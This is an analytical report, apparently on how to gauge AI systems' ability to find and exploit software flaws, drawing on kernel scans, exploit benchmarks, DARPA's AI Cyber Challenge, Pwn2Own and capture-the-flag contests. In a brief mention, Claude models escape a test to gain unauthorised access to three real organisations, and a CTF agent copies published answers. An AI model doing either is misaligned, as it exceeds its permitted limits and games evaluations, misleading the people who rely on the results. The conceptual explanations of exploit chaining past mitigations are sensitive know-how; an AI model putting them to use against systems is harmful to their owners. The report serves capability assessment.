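News reports such as *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) put the price at roughly $1,280 per flaw. For an attacker whose target resembles Google's set-up, $57,600 per usable flaw is closer, though that is too high if OpenAI tried only some of its exploits there. The signal causes false alarms mainly because people count all the flaws found rather than those that would work against the attacker's target. The smaller count is still impressive. OpenNET notes that kernelCTF's contestants demonstrated 26 privilege-escalation exploits in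 all of 2026, so one automated run produced almost as many as a year of competition.

All 948 flaws also require an account on the machine, so they help with the second step of a break-in, not the first. Flaws attackers can use from outside are worth more and seem harder for AI to exploit. In a talk reported in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, Nicholas Carlini described several Linux memory flaws found with an AI model as "remotely exploitable" and said he had never found one before. But his team's account of Mythos Preview reports that several thousand scans of the kernel produced no working remote exploit, because the kernel's layered defences prevented it.

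### What the average cost hides

The search of OpenBSD produced uneven results. Its thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen lesser findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. If each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding such a flaw, a thousand runs would give a 63% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 runs, or up to $60,000 at the same price.

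The Linux figure of $1.21 million is what a customer would pay OpenAI for the computing, and it excludes the cost of the staff who built the system. But it is only a little more than RAND's budget limit for a single operation at OC3, the level of major criminal groups, and the resulting exploits could be used in many operations.

OpenAI had run a similar system in July with a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which found and exploited 166 flaws for about $514,000. The October run found 5.7 times as many but cost more than twice as much. The cost per flaw fell from about $3,100 to $1,280, a drop of almost 60% in three months.

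The run covered about 2.8 million lines, 7% of the kernel, and found roughly one exploitable flaw per 3,000 lines. The scouts had picked those lines because they looked promising, so the rest of the kernel probably has fewer flaws per line. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the same rate to all 40 million lines, which would give a total of more than 13,000 flaws.

### Linux's flaw count in 2026

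The public catalogue of known software flaws (CVEs) shows the same trend from outside the AI companies. Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman's figures, reported by TechSpot (2026), show about 500 recorded flaws for each release from version 6.9 to 6.19. The number rose to around 1,000 from version 7.0 and passed 1,500 with version 7.2. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers who say they are "completely overwhelmed". Two years ago they received two or three reports a week, and in 2026 they get five to ten a day.

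The kernel's developers give a CVE number to almost any fix that might matter for security. They adopted this practice in 2024, before version 6.9 came out, so it probably doesn't explain the jump. AI tools caught most of the bugs in recent releases, according to TechSpot, but the vast majority of the recorded flaws are low-priority or affect obsolete drivers and features. The maintainers removed a batch of old drivers this year instead of repairing them. The count is therefore good evidence that AI finds many flaws, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous they are.

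A few finds matter much more than the rest. The Stack's *Linux bug "Copy Fail"* describes a flaw that turned up after the security tool Xint Code had used a language model to examine the kernel for "about an hour". A short Python script could use the flaw to gain full control on many versions of Linux, which makes it more useful to an attacker than hundreds of flaws in forgotten drivers.

### Smaller models and faster repairs

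Less capable models can find some of the same flaws, which suggests that we can learn little about the best models from such finds. Heelan's test partly supports this. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a weaker model than o3, found the flaw he already knew about in 3 of 100 runs when he gave it the relevant 3,300 lines of code. But o3's success rate fell from 8% to 1% when he gave it four times as much code. Recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it in a whole program, so a small model's success with an extract doesn't show that it could have found the flaw without one.

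Someone could cut a program into extracts and run a cheap model on each. At o3's rate of false reports, 100 runs on each of 1,000 extracts would produce 28,000 false reports. A person couldn't check that many, but a system that runs the program and detects crashes could discard most of them. Weaker models can therefore probably find many flaws if they have good automatic checking. TechSpot reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects. If so, finding flaws in tested software no longer requires the leading model, and many groups beyond the few leading developers can do it.

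A second objection is that these searches mostly help defenders, who fix the flaws they find. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to roughly 50 organisations that maintain important software. Each fix takes a flaw away from every attacker who knew about it, perhaps including states that had kept it secret for years. But the fixes come slowly, and AI can still find other flaws after one is fixed.

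Whether defenders can catch up depends on how many flaws are left, which can be estimated from the overlap between separate searches. If two independent searches each find 500 flaws and share 50, the total is probably around 5,000 (500 × 500 ÷ 50). If they share 400, it is about 625. Real searches tend to find the same easy flaws, so this method underestimates the total. When OpenAI finished its run, kernel developers had fixed 61 of the flaws and were preparing fixes for 43, and another 299 were under public discussion. Those figures include other people's work, so some of the 948 may not have been zero-days, and several groups now seem to be finding the same Linux flaws. It would be good evidence that defenders were winning if stronger models began to find fewer new flaws in the same code, but the rise from July to October suggests the opposite.

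### How far the signal trails the capability

This signal appears quickly when a developer wants to publish. OpenAI's Linux run took place in October 2026, and the results came out on 4 November. Anthropic's researchers described the flaws Mythos Preview had found after testing it for about a month. Details of individual flaws take longer, because Anthropic allows up to 135 days for a fix before it publishes them. Linux's flaw counts come out with each release, about every two months, and lag further because someone has to report and fix a flaw before it is counted.

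These delays begin when someone runs the search, but a model may have had the ability for some time before then. Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from specific training by Anthropic, so a developer could have such a model without knowing it. An intelligence service that ran the same search would keep the results secret, and the flaws would become public only if someone else found them or caught the service using them.

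## When can AI turn a flaw into a working break-in?

Anyone who finds a flaw still has to write an exploit for it, and most flaws never get one. Operating systems and browsers have protections that often stop an attacker from using an unfixed flaw. OpenAI's search of Linux produced working exploits for 948 flaws, but only 21 of them worked in Google's hardened set-up.

### What stands between a flaw and an exploit

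In the imagined break-in at the engineering firm, an overlong file name spilled out of its space in memory and overwrote the address of the next instructions. On a modern server that would probably fail. The program may keep a secret random number, called a canary, between the space and the address. The spill overwrites the canary too, and the program stops when it finds that the number has changed, before using the address. Another protection marks memory that holds incoming data so that the processor won't run it as code. Attackers get around this by stringing together pieces of the program's own code, but they have to know where those pieces are, and the operating system can put them in a different random place each time it starts. If there are 500 possible places, a blind guess will be wrong 499 times out of 500, and a wrong guess will probably crash the machine.

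Attackers usually get around randomisation by using a second flaw that leaks some of the memory's contents and reveals the location. Carlini and colleagues describe a Linux exploit in which Mythos Preview used one flaw to learn where the kernel was, another to read an important record, and a third to write to memory that the kernel had already released. None of the three flaws would have been much use alone. The team has nearly a dozen Linux exploits that each combine two to four flaws in this way.

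Browsers run web pages in a sandbox, so a flaw in the code that runs a page's programs gives an attacker control of one tab at best. Reaching the user's files takes at least one more flaw somewhere else. Chaining more exploits together also makes an attack less reliable. If four exploits each work 80% of the time, independently of one another, all four work only 41% of the time, and a failed attempt may crash the program and leave evidence for defenders to investigate.

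An exploit is therefore a stronger signal than a flaw. A flaw report may describe a mistake that nobody could use, but a working exploit has got past every protection that was switched on. How strong the signal is depends heavily on which protections those were. Mythos Preview's exploit for the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw let anyone on the internet take full control of certain file servers without a password, but it is weaker evidence of state-level ability because two protections were absent. FreeBSD doesn't load its kernel at a random location, and its settings add canaries only to functions that handle text, whereas the programmer had declared the space in the vulnerable function as numbers. The model still had to solve some problems, such as splitting an attack of more than 1,000 bytes over six messages because only 200 bytes fitted into each. Carlini and colleagues count this exploit among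 the simplest they have.

### From two Firefox exploits to 181

The clearest comparison between two models comes from the Firefox browser. In March 2026, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the flaws it had already found in Firefox and asked it to write exploits for them (*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). An exploit counted only if it read and wrote a file on the target machine, as a real attacker's would. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in computing. The researchers concluded that it was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that finding a flaw cost roughly a tenth as much as exploiting one.

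In April, Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, and it wrote working exploits 181 times. In another 29 attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on, but didn't finish the exploit.

The 181 exploits attacked Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages, and the March test was deliberately run without the browser's sandbox. Ben Asher and colleagues thought Firefox's other defences would have stopped Opus 4.6's two exploits. Mythos Preview must have exploited some flaws more than once to reach 181, because Anthropic had sent Mozilla only 112 reports in total. The result is still a strong comparison between the models, because both had the same task.

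Mythos Preview took complete control of ten programs in Anthropic's five-tier crash test on OSS-Fuzz programs. This test was harder than the Firefox test in one way, because the model also had to find the flaws. But the model attacked the programs through harnesses built for fuzzing. A real attacker would have to reach the same code from outside and then do something useful with the control they gained.

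The improvement also shows up outside Anthropic's own tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them about writing exploits, and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development.

### ExploitBench, and what a perfect score means

One of the hardest of these benchmarks is *ExploitBench* (2026), by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Chrome and Edge. For each one, Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix for the flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself.

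The benchmark in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) divides exploit-writing into 16 abilities on five levels, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker likes. A program checks each ability. At the higher levels, it reruns the exploit with the memory arranged differently each time, so a model can't pass by copying in an address that worked once.

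Every model could trigger the flaws, but almost all got stuck in V8's inner sandbox, which is separate from the browser's. Mythos Preview got out and ran its own code for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this for even one flaw with the same tools. One of Mythos Preview's exploits surprised Lee. The published exploits for that flaw worked only some of the time, which is a problem for real attackers because they may get only one try. Lee had discussed a more reliable approach with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried it out, although nobody had published the technique.

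ExploitGym, a benchmark from several universities, is broader, with 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and programs from OSS-Fuzz. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them within two hours each, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. In another 69 cases, Mythos Preview broke in through a different flaw from the one it had been given. Several protections were switched off in these runs, so the results are better evidence of the difference between the models than of their ability to break into hardened targets.

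Cheng and colleagues published these results in May, and by September OpenAI had reported that its model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Some of that score may have come from memory, since exploits for some of the flaws are public and Lee and Brumley had put the full records of public models' attempts online. OpenAI had the same concern, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. On that test, Astra got its own code to run far more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used much less text. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit chain. These are better evidence than the perfect score because Astra can't have memorised them.

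Even with a perfect score, an attacker has only taken over one browser tab, so OpenAI also relied on expert-led assessments when it judged that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In those assessments, Astra built its chain against a hardened browser from previously unknown flaws. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control. Used together on one machine, two such chains would do much of what Operation Triangulation's exploits did, except that somebody would have to open a file first. However, OpenAI presented them as separate results. The threshold also refers to "many" hardened systems, and these assessments covered one browser and one operating system.

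OpenAI tested Astra with the permissions it gives to approved defenders, so ordinary customers can't get the same help. The company released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). In May, Cheng and colleagues had expected models at Mythos Preview's level to become widely available in six to twelve months. It took less than four months, if we count a model whose strongest hacking abilities are held back.

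### Anthropic's five exploit chains

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased research model built against some of the most widely used software. The table is based on the summary in The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026).

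| Target | Effect | Condition needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Runs code on the computer, outside the browser's sandbox | The user visits a malicious page |
| Safari | Reads the user's data on other sites, such as email or a bank account | The user visits a malicious page while signed in to those sites |
| Android | Copies photos and other data from a locked phone | The attacker has the phone and connects a cable |
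| Windows | Crashes a server, and can keep it down by repeating the attack | The server answers requests in HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol |
| Linux | Gives full control of a server without a login or a click | A program on the server accepts multipath TCP, which lets one connection use several network routes |

Only the Chrome and Linux attacks let the attacker run code remotely on someone else's machine. The Windows attack is a nuisance to the server's owner but doesn't give the attacker access. *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the Android attack took files from a locked Pixel 9. This attack would be most useful to thieves, and to police or border guards who can seize a phone.

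The Chrome chain shows why attackers need several flaws. The first flaw let an attacker corrupt memory in V8, and the second let them escape V8's inner sandbox and take over the part of Chrome that displays the page. The third revealed the memory layout of the browser's main process, which has more rights. With that layout, an attacker could use the fourth to run code outside the browser's sandbox. On an ordinary Mac, the chain opened the Calculator app within seconds of the page loading, a harmless way to prove that it could have started any other program. Anthropic also reported 62 serious Chrome flaws to Google, including 13 ways out of the sandbox. An attacker with that many flaws could replace one as soon as Google fixed it.

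The Linux exploit is the biggest advance on April's results, because Mythos Preview had been unable to exploit the kernel remotely. The exploit works only if a program enables multipath TCP, but server programs written in the language Go have done so by default since February 2025, according to OpenNET's *Удалённо эксплуатируемая уязвимость в TCP-стеке ядра Linux* (2026). The popular web server Caddy is one of these programs.

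Software makers disagree about how serious the flaw is. The kernel's team rated it 9.8 out of 10, while Red Hat, Amazon, Oracle and SUSE rated it between 5.9 and 8.1, according to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026). Two days after Anthropic described the exploit, Ubuntu and Red Hat still offered no fixed kernel, so their customers could install every available update and still have the flaw.

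### Breaking a product and breaching an organisation

Suppose an attacker has the Chrome chain and wants a rival developer's model weights. The attacker must first get an employee to open a page. If the attacker emails a link to 100 people and each has a 3% chance of opening it, the chance that somebody opens it is 95%. So needing a click hardly protects a large organisation. But if each person also has a 2% chance of reporting the email, the chance that somebody reports it is 87%. A no-click attack is valuable mainly because it gives nobody this opportunity to report it.

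The attacker's code then runs on one employee's Mac, where security software may notice a browser starting an unusual program. The employee may have no access to the weights, and the attacker still has to move through a monitored network and get terabytes of data out. The chain gets past one layer of a hardened target's defenses, although probably the one that used to require the rarest skill. It would do much more damage if used against millions of ordinary people, because most of them have no other defenses.

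Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems. These incidents are evidence about hardened targets only if the organisations were well defended and someone was monitoring their systems.

Faster exploit-writing weakens prompt patching, a defence that every hardened target relies on. Attackers can use a fix to locate the flaw it repairs. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built 8 working exploits. It also used 21 fixes to the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public, to build 8 exploit chains that gave an ordinary user full control. It produced its first demonstration attack on a Windows flaw within 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).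 A company that installs every fix within a week is fairly careful by ordinary standards, but it could be exposed to attacks like these for most of that week. Anthropic notes that attackers still need time and resources to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

### How much people contributed

AI developers are least precise about how much humans contributed to some of their strongest results. The best account of the human contribution comes from a weaker result. In April 2026, a researcher at a security company used Claude Opus to attack the chat program Discord's built-in copy of Chrome, which was nine major versions out of date. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) reports that the work cost $2,283 and took a week of back and forth, with an expert spending about 20 hours getting the model out of dead ends.

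Mythos Preview needed no help with the FreeBSD exploit after the first request. Also working alone, it picked the 40 most promising flaws from a list of 100 known Linux flaws and wrote working privilege-escalation exploits for more than half of them. The two exploits that Carlini and colleagues published need a permission that most hardened machines don't grant. For browsers, the model found the flaws and built the first stage of the attacks by itself, but staff then worked with it to make them more serious. One resulting web page let the attacker write directly to the visitor's operating system kernel.

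The benchmark results involve no human help during the attempt. For Astra's browser and operating-system chains, "expert-led" could mean that experts only picked the targets and checked the results, or that they steered the model at every turn. OpenAI did not say how much of the work the experts did. Anthropic says its five chains took only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement", but The Hacker News notes that the company didn't say what people did at each step. Google's release notes credit some of the Chrome fixes to a named Anthropic researcher, "assisted by Claude", but this doesn't show how much the researcher did, because a person has to sign the report however the work was done.

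Experts outside the AI developers are using AI to get results that a model alone did not get in April. Mythos Preview had found a memory flaw in the software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but couldn't turn it into a working exploit. Later in the year, the security company pwn.ai took up a challenge from the cloud company Vercel to break out of its sandbox. Yibelo's *PwnEscape* describes how the team and its AI system found a promising Linux flaw within three days and eventually used it to get from a virtual machine to the computer running it. The two cases involved different flaws, so they don't show how much the people added.

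Exploits built with human help don't count towards the first condition of OpenAI's threshold, but needing some help would hardly slow down an attacker. Ten professionals, the team size RAND expects of a major criminal group, have about 4,800 hours if they work full time for three months. That is enough for 240 exploits at 20 hours of help each. Current browsers are harder to exploit than Discord's old one, but newer models also need less help.

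### Which exploit results would still be news?

After the results of 2026, another exploit for a known V8 flaw or another privilege escalation on Linux should barely change anyone's estimate of what AI can do. Closed-source software is no longer much of a test either, because Mythos Preview could take a compiled program, reconstruct plausible source code from it and search that code for flaws. Carlini and colleagues used this method to find flaws that gave them full control of smartphones.

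A remote Linux exploit that worked on default settings, without multipath TCP, would be a significant advance. OpenNET thinks one may be possible because the flaw is in the code for ordinary connections, but nobody has demonstrated it. A chain of exploits that takes over a fully updated phone through a message its owner never sees, as Triangulation's did, would also be significant. Anthropic's phone attack requires a cable, and its browser attacks require the victim to visit a web page. If an AI also worked out undocumented hardware controls, as Triangulation's attackers somehow did, that would partly answer whether experiments can replace a spy.

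Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack tedious from defences that form a hard barrier. They expect the first kind to weaken considerably, because a model can work through large numbers of tedious steps. They count randomised memory locations and the ban on running data as code among the hard barriers, which they expect to stay important. An AI that regularly got past such barriers without needing an extra flaw for each would be more surprising than a long list of new exploits.

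The largest gap in the public evidence is whether defenders would notice the attack. Anthropic built its five exploit chains in a lab, and a benchmark's scoring program checks only whether the code ran. A convincing test would run a remote, no-click chain against fully updated machines with default settings while experienced defenders watched, without knowing when the attack would come. The exploit would have to work the first time, and the defenders would have to find nothing in their logs afterwards.

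## What do hacking competitions show about autonomous attack?

AI developers rarely explain how much their staff helped with an exploit. In a competition, the organisers decide in advance how much human help is allowed, and they give all entrants the same targets and the same amount of time. The largest competition for autonomous systems so far was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025.

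### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

Each team built a system to find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in summer 2025. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the competition using the organisers' records and the teams' code. Some of these researchers had competed, including one from the winning team.

The organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs such as the network analyser Wireshark. They based most on old public flaws but wrote them afresh so that language models couldn't have memorised the answers. The systems then ran for about 143 hours without their builders having access. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. A system had twelve hours for tasks that involved searching a whole program, and six hours for tasks that showed it a recent code change that might contain the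 flaw.

A proof, meaning an input that made the program crash or misbehave, earned up to 2 points. A patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program earned up to 6, and correctly judging whether another tool's warning was real earned up to 1. Linking the proof and the patch for the same flaw earned a bonus. The points for proofs, patches and judgements fell steadily to half by the deadline. The scoring program multiplied each task's score by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of accurate submissions. A system with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, while one with 40% accuracy lost 13%.

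A system earned 12 points if it immediately found a flaw, fixed it and linked the fix to the flaw, but only 2 of those points were for proving the flaw existed. A team could therefore do well with a system that was mediocre at finding and proving flaws, which is the part an attacker needs.

### Why the final has two success rates

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems searched 54 million lines of code, found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. Axios reported at the time that they had found 77% of 70 flaws and patched 61%. DARPA then recounted the planted flaws and found only 63, which raised the rates to 86% and 68%. DARPA's text describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but it is the share of all 63 planted flaws. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they found.

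The 86% is also the combined result of seven systems. Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second, reported finding 28 flaws, which is at most 44% of those planted.

In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 22 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%), according to DARPA (2024), which implies a total of about 60. The rise to 86% overstates how much the AI improved. The semifinal's organisers ran nearly 40 systems in a tightly restricted environment and gave credit for a patch only if the system had proved the flaw itself. The finalists had another year to prepare, ran their systems on their own cloud machines and could earn points for patches alone.

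DARPA also put the average cost at about $152 per competition task, but that is not the cost of finding a flaw. The winning system, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, spent about $103,000 in total, using 87% of its computing budget and 59% of its language-model budget. The final had 53 challenge projects, so Atlantis spent an average of almost $2,000 on each. DARPA must have been counting much smaller tasks. A year later, OpenAI paid less, about $1,280, for each working Linux exploit.

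### Fuzzing, language models and breakdowns

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how many of the planted flaws had needed AI to find. They ran ordinary fuzzing on the same programs three times, for up to six hours each time, and compared the results with the competition's.

| | C programs | Java programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Fuzzing alone could find | 30 | 4 | 34 |
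| Only the competing systems found | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Ordinary fuzzing missed 22 of the 54 flaws that the competing systems found. Zhang and colleagues credit these 22 finds mainly to language models. One team's system used only ordinary fuzzing and language models, and it found several of the flaws that fuzzing had missed. Triggering some of these flaws required a valid spreadsheet or PDF with particular contents. The comparison somewhat favors fuzzing, because the researchers ran it only on harnesses they knew could reach a flaw, while the competing systems had to divide their computing among as many as 55 harnesses for one program.

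However, 15 of the 22 flaws were in tasks where the system could see the recent change to the code. This fits Heelan's experience with o3, which did much better with a short extract than with a long one. The organisers had also deliberately made the flaws in some programs easy to find, because they wanted to test patching there.

Reliability affected the ranking more than skill did. Atlantis scored 392.8 points and Trail of Bits' system scored 219.4, largely because Atlantis kept working through all seven phases. Trail of Bits' system stopped after the third phase, and third-place Theori's system stopped after the fourth. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw and then crashed. Theori would have come second if it hadn't lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions.

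Many of the other failures were mundane. Wireshark's 47 harnesses took up 455 megabytes each, enough to fill some systems' disks. One flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tested each proof once discarded valid proofs. However, triggering the two C flaws that nobody found took exact calculations, some involving encryption, that the language models kept getting wrong. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that only applied basic techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three.

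Such breakdowns matter less for attackers than the scores suggest, because a criminal whose system crashes overnight can restart it in the morning. The competition rules forbade this. Breakdowns would matter more inside a victim's network, where a program that fills a disk may alert the staff.

### How much of this carries over to attack?

To prove a flaw in this competition, a system usually only had to cause a crash, and it never had to get past a canary, randomised memory or a sandbox. The systems attacked the code through harnesses, as Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's crash test, and no one was trying to detect or stop them. A perfect score would therefore have been evidence that a system could find flaws, but almost no evidence that it could break in.

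DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge was closer to offence than its later AI Cyber Challenge, which used real software but did not have competitors attack one another. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes how seven machines in the 2016 contest attacked one another's programs for nearly ten hours while protecting their own. Those programs were written for the contest and ran on a purpose-built operating system, so the machines' success is little evidence of how they would have done against real software.

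Planted flaws also differ from natural ones because they haven't survived years of fuzzing and review. A few of the planted flaws were backdoors marked with the word "flag". The real flaws that the systems found by accident are better evidence. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues count 25 in ten projects.

More such evidence came after the final, when DARPA ran a bonus round that offered the finalists up to $1.4 million to use their systems on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and earned $830,000. The teams first had to adapt their systems, partly because natural flaws look different from the ones DARPA planted and partly because maintainers need reports they can read. FuzzingBrain, which came fourth, lists 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers have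 confirmed 43 of those flaws. These results are strong evidence that the systems can find flaws the organisers didn't plant. But OpenAI's later run on Linux found more than eleven times as many flaws as the whole bonus round, with a working exploit for each.

One skill from the competition carries over fairly directly to attack. A system that can read a small change to a program and work out which input triggers the flaw in that change should also be good at turning security fixes into N-day exploits. The finalists had to release their systems as open source, so anyone can now download and run them. The contest mainly provides a minimum estimate of the capabilities available to a moderately skilled group since late 2025.

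### Pwn2Own

Contestants at Pwn2Own have to break into real, fully updated products. The Zero Day Initiative, a flaw-buying programme owned by the security company Trend Micro, publishes a list of targets with a prize for each. The products' makers know what is on the list but not which flaws the contestants have found. The rules for October 2026 require an exploit to get past the target's memory protections and, in most cases, fully out of its sandbox. The contestant gets three tries of ten minutes each, so an exploit that works half the time will win 88% of the time. A real attacker might be caught after the first failure.

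Most of the teams Trend Micro spoke to at the Berlin contest in May 2026 had used AI agents to look for flaws and develop exploits, and only a few had worked entirely without AI. Contestants demonstrated 47 zero-days and earned $1,298,250, a record for the event. One chained four flaws to escape the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser when a user loaded a page. Another broke out of a virtual machine and changed a different customer's machine on the same computer.

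Nobody has published how much of the work in these competitions the AI did. A contestant who has AI summarise code and one who leaves it running for a week and collects a finished exploit would both count as using AI agents. If an expert team won before AI and still wins now, its wins don't show which way it used AI.

The number of exploits is also a poor measure, because the event has limited room. Berlin was the first event in Pwn2Own's 19 years to reach capacity. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* reports that registration closed a week before the contest and that some of the people turned away published their exploits. Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026) reports a 450% rise in submissions to the organiser and attributes it to AI. Many submissions may be worthless, but people turned away with working exploits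 are a stronger sign that exploits have become easier to make.

The next contest, in Ireland in October, had 98 zero-days (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*), up from 73 a year earlier (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025*). The targets changed between the two contests, so AI is only one possible reason for the increase. Exploits for a single phone, Google's Pixel 10, earned $560,000 of the prize money (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*).

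One of the Pixel teams is linked to the AI Cyber Challenge. Theori turned its system, which had crashed test programs in that contest, into a commercial product called Xint, and a team named Xint came second in Ireland after breaking remotely into a current phone, the Pixel 10. The team earned $150,000, half the advertised prize, and at least one flaw it used was already known. If the AI did most of the work on that exploit, this is among the most important competition results of the year, but Gibson's report doesn't cover how the team found or built it.

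### Capture-the-flag contests and bug-bounty rankings

In a capture-the-flag contest, players break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Organisers write new puzzles for each event, so an AI can't look up the solutions. Shapira describes a test in which three models solved 14.4% of published puzzles on average, but only 6.3% of those in live contests. When one agent could search the web, it copied the answer to a published puzzle 63 times.

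In a contest between AI agents and human teams in March 2025, four of the seven agents solved 19 of 20 puzzles, and the best came 20th of 403 registered teams. The same agents did much worse at Cyber Apocalypse, a broader event with 8,129 human teams, where the best solved 20 of 62 puzzles and came 859th. By 2026, a system from Veria Labs could solve all 52 puzzles at BSidesSF, where it came first of 688 teams. That ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds because fifteen other teams solved every puzzle, so the puzzles were too easy to separate the best entrants.

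AI has been slower to succeed at the hardest contests. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reported in April that AI working alone still couldn't solve most puzzles at contests like DEF CON's, the best-known one. At DEF CON in August 2025, players had solved two puzzles with major help from language models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the same month as the report, so the report's assessment is probably out of date. In another 2026 contest, run by the training company Hack The Box, the best human team beat the best AI team. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* adds that 17 of the top 25 finishers had AI agents, which suggests that strong players gained the most from them. Other organisers ban AI. EPFL, the Swiss university behind LakeCTF, banned it from that contest's final, so the ranking there is not evidence of how well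 AI performs.

Some contests also have opponents. DEF CON's finalists attack one another's programs while protecting their own. In a contest for US college students, experts attack networks that the students defend. In 2026, Anthropic entered a team made up only of AI agents. It had up to 32 agents, while each of the other teams had eight students, and it came seventh of 11, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). The attackers used AI agents too, but kept them under close control. Because this contest tested AI as a defender, it is less relevant here than one in which an all-AI team attacked experienced defenders would be.

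Bug-bounty rankings are the least informative of these signals. Companies pay outsiders who report flaws in their products, and the platforms that handle the reports rank people by the points they earn. In 2025 XBOW, an AI system that tests websites, topped the US ranking on HackerOne, one of the largest platforms. XBOW's staff checked the reports before they went out. That was impressive output, but points build up over many reports. A system that reports hundreds of moderate website flaws can therefore outrank somebody who spends a year on one iPhone exploit chain, even though a state would much rather employ the person who built the chain.

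### The result that would change most minds

Pwn2Own offers $300,000 for taking over a current iPhone, Pixel or Samsung Galaxy through a WhatsApp message that the owner never taps, which is close to the first step of Operation Triangulation. If an AI system won that prize and several others at the same event, without human help after the targets were announced, it would come close to meeting OpenAI's first condition for Critical. Outsiders would also have much better grounds for believing the result, because the organiser chooses the targets, checks the exploits and has nothing to gain from overstating what a model can do.

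Pwn2Own's organiser would need to add one rule from DARPA's contest, that builders can't interact with their system while it works. Pwn2Own's rules require a person on site, but that person could just connect the laptop. A win under these conditions wouldn't show whether the AI could stay hidden inside a company's network, because nobody at Pwn2Own is watching for an intruder.

The absence of such a win shows very little. An intelligence service wouldn't enter, and a developer with a stronger unreleased model has no need to. Newcomers may not get in either. The Ireland contest required entrants to have already earned at least $15,000 from the organiser, though the organiser could admit up to ten others at its discretion. Each entrant could attack at most five targets.

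### The wait for the next contest

Contests add a delay because their dates are fixed. If an ability appears at a random time and the relevant contest is held once a year, the public waits six months on average, and longer if entrants need time to build something with it. The AI Cyber Challenge's scored round was already running on 2 July 2025, according to Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025), but DARPA did not announce the winners until 8 August. Zhang and colleagues published their analysis in February 2026, the same month Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws.

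Teams in the final also did not always use the strongest models available. Trail of Bits avoided expensive reasoning models because it thought cheaper ones would be enough for well-defined tasks. DARPA had published the scoring rules before the final's practice rounds, so the teams spent months preparing for a contest in which patches were worth three times as much as proofs. If a model had become much better at writing exploits in that time, the improvement would not have shown up in the final's results.

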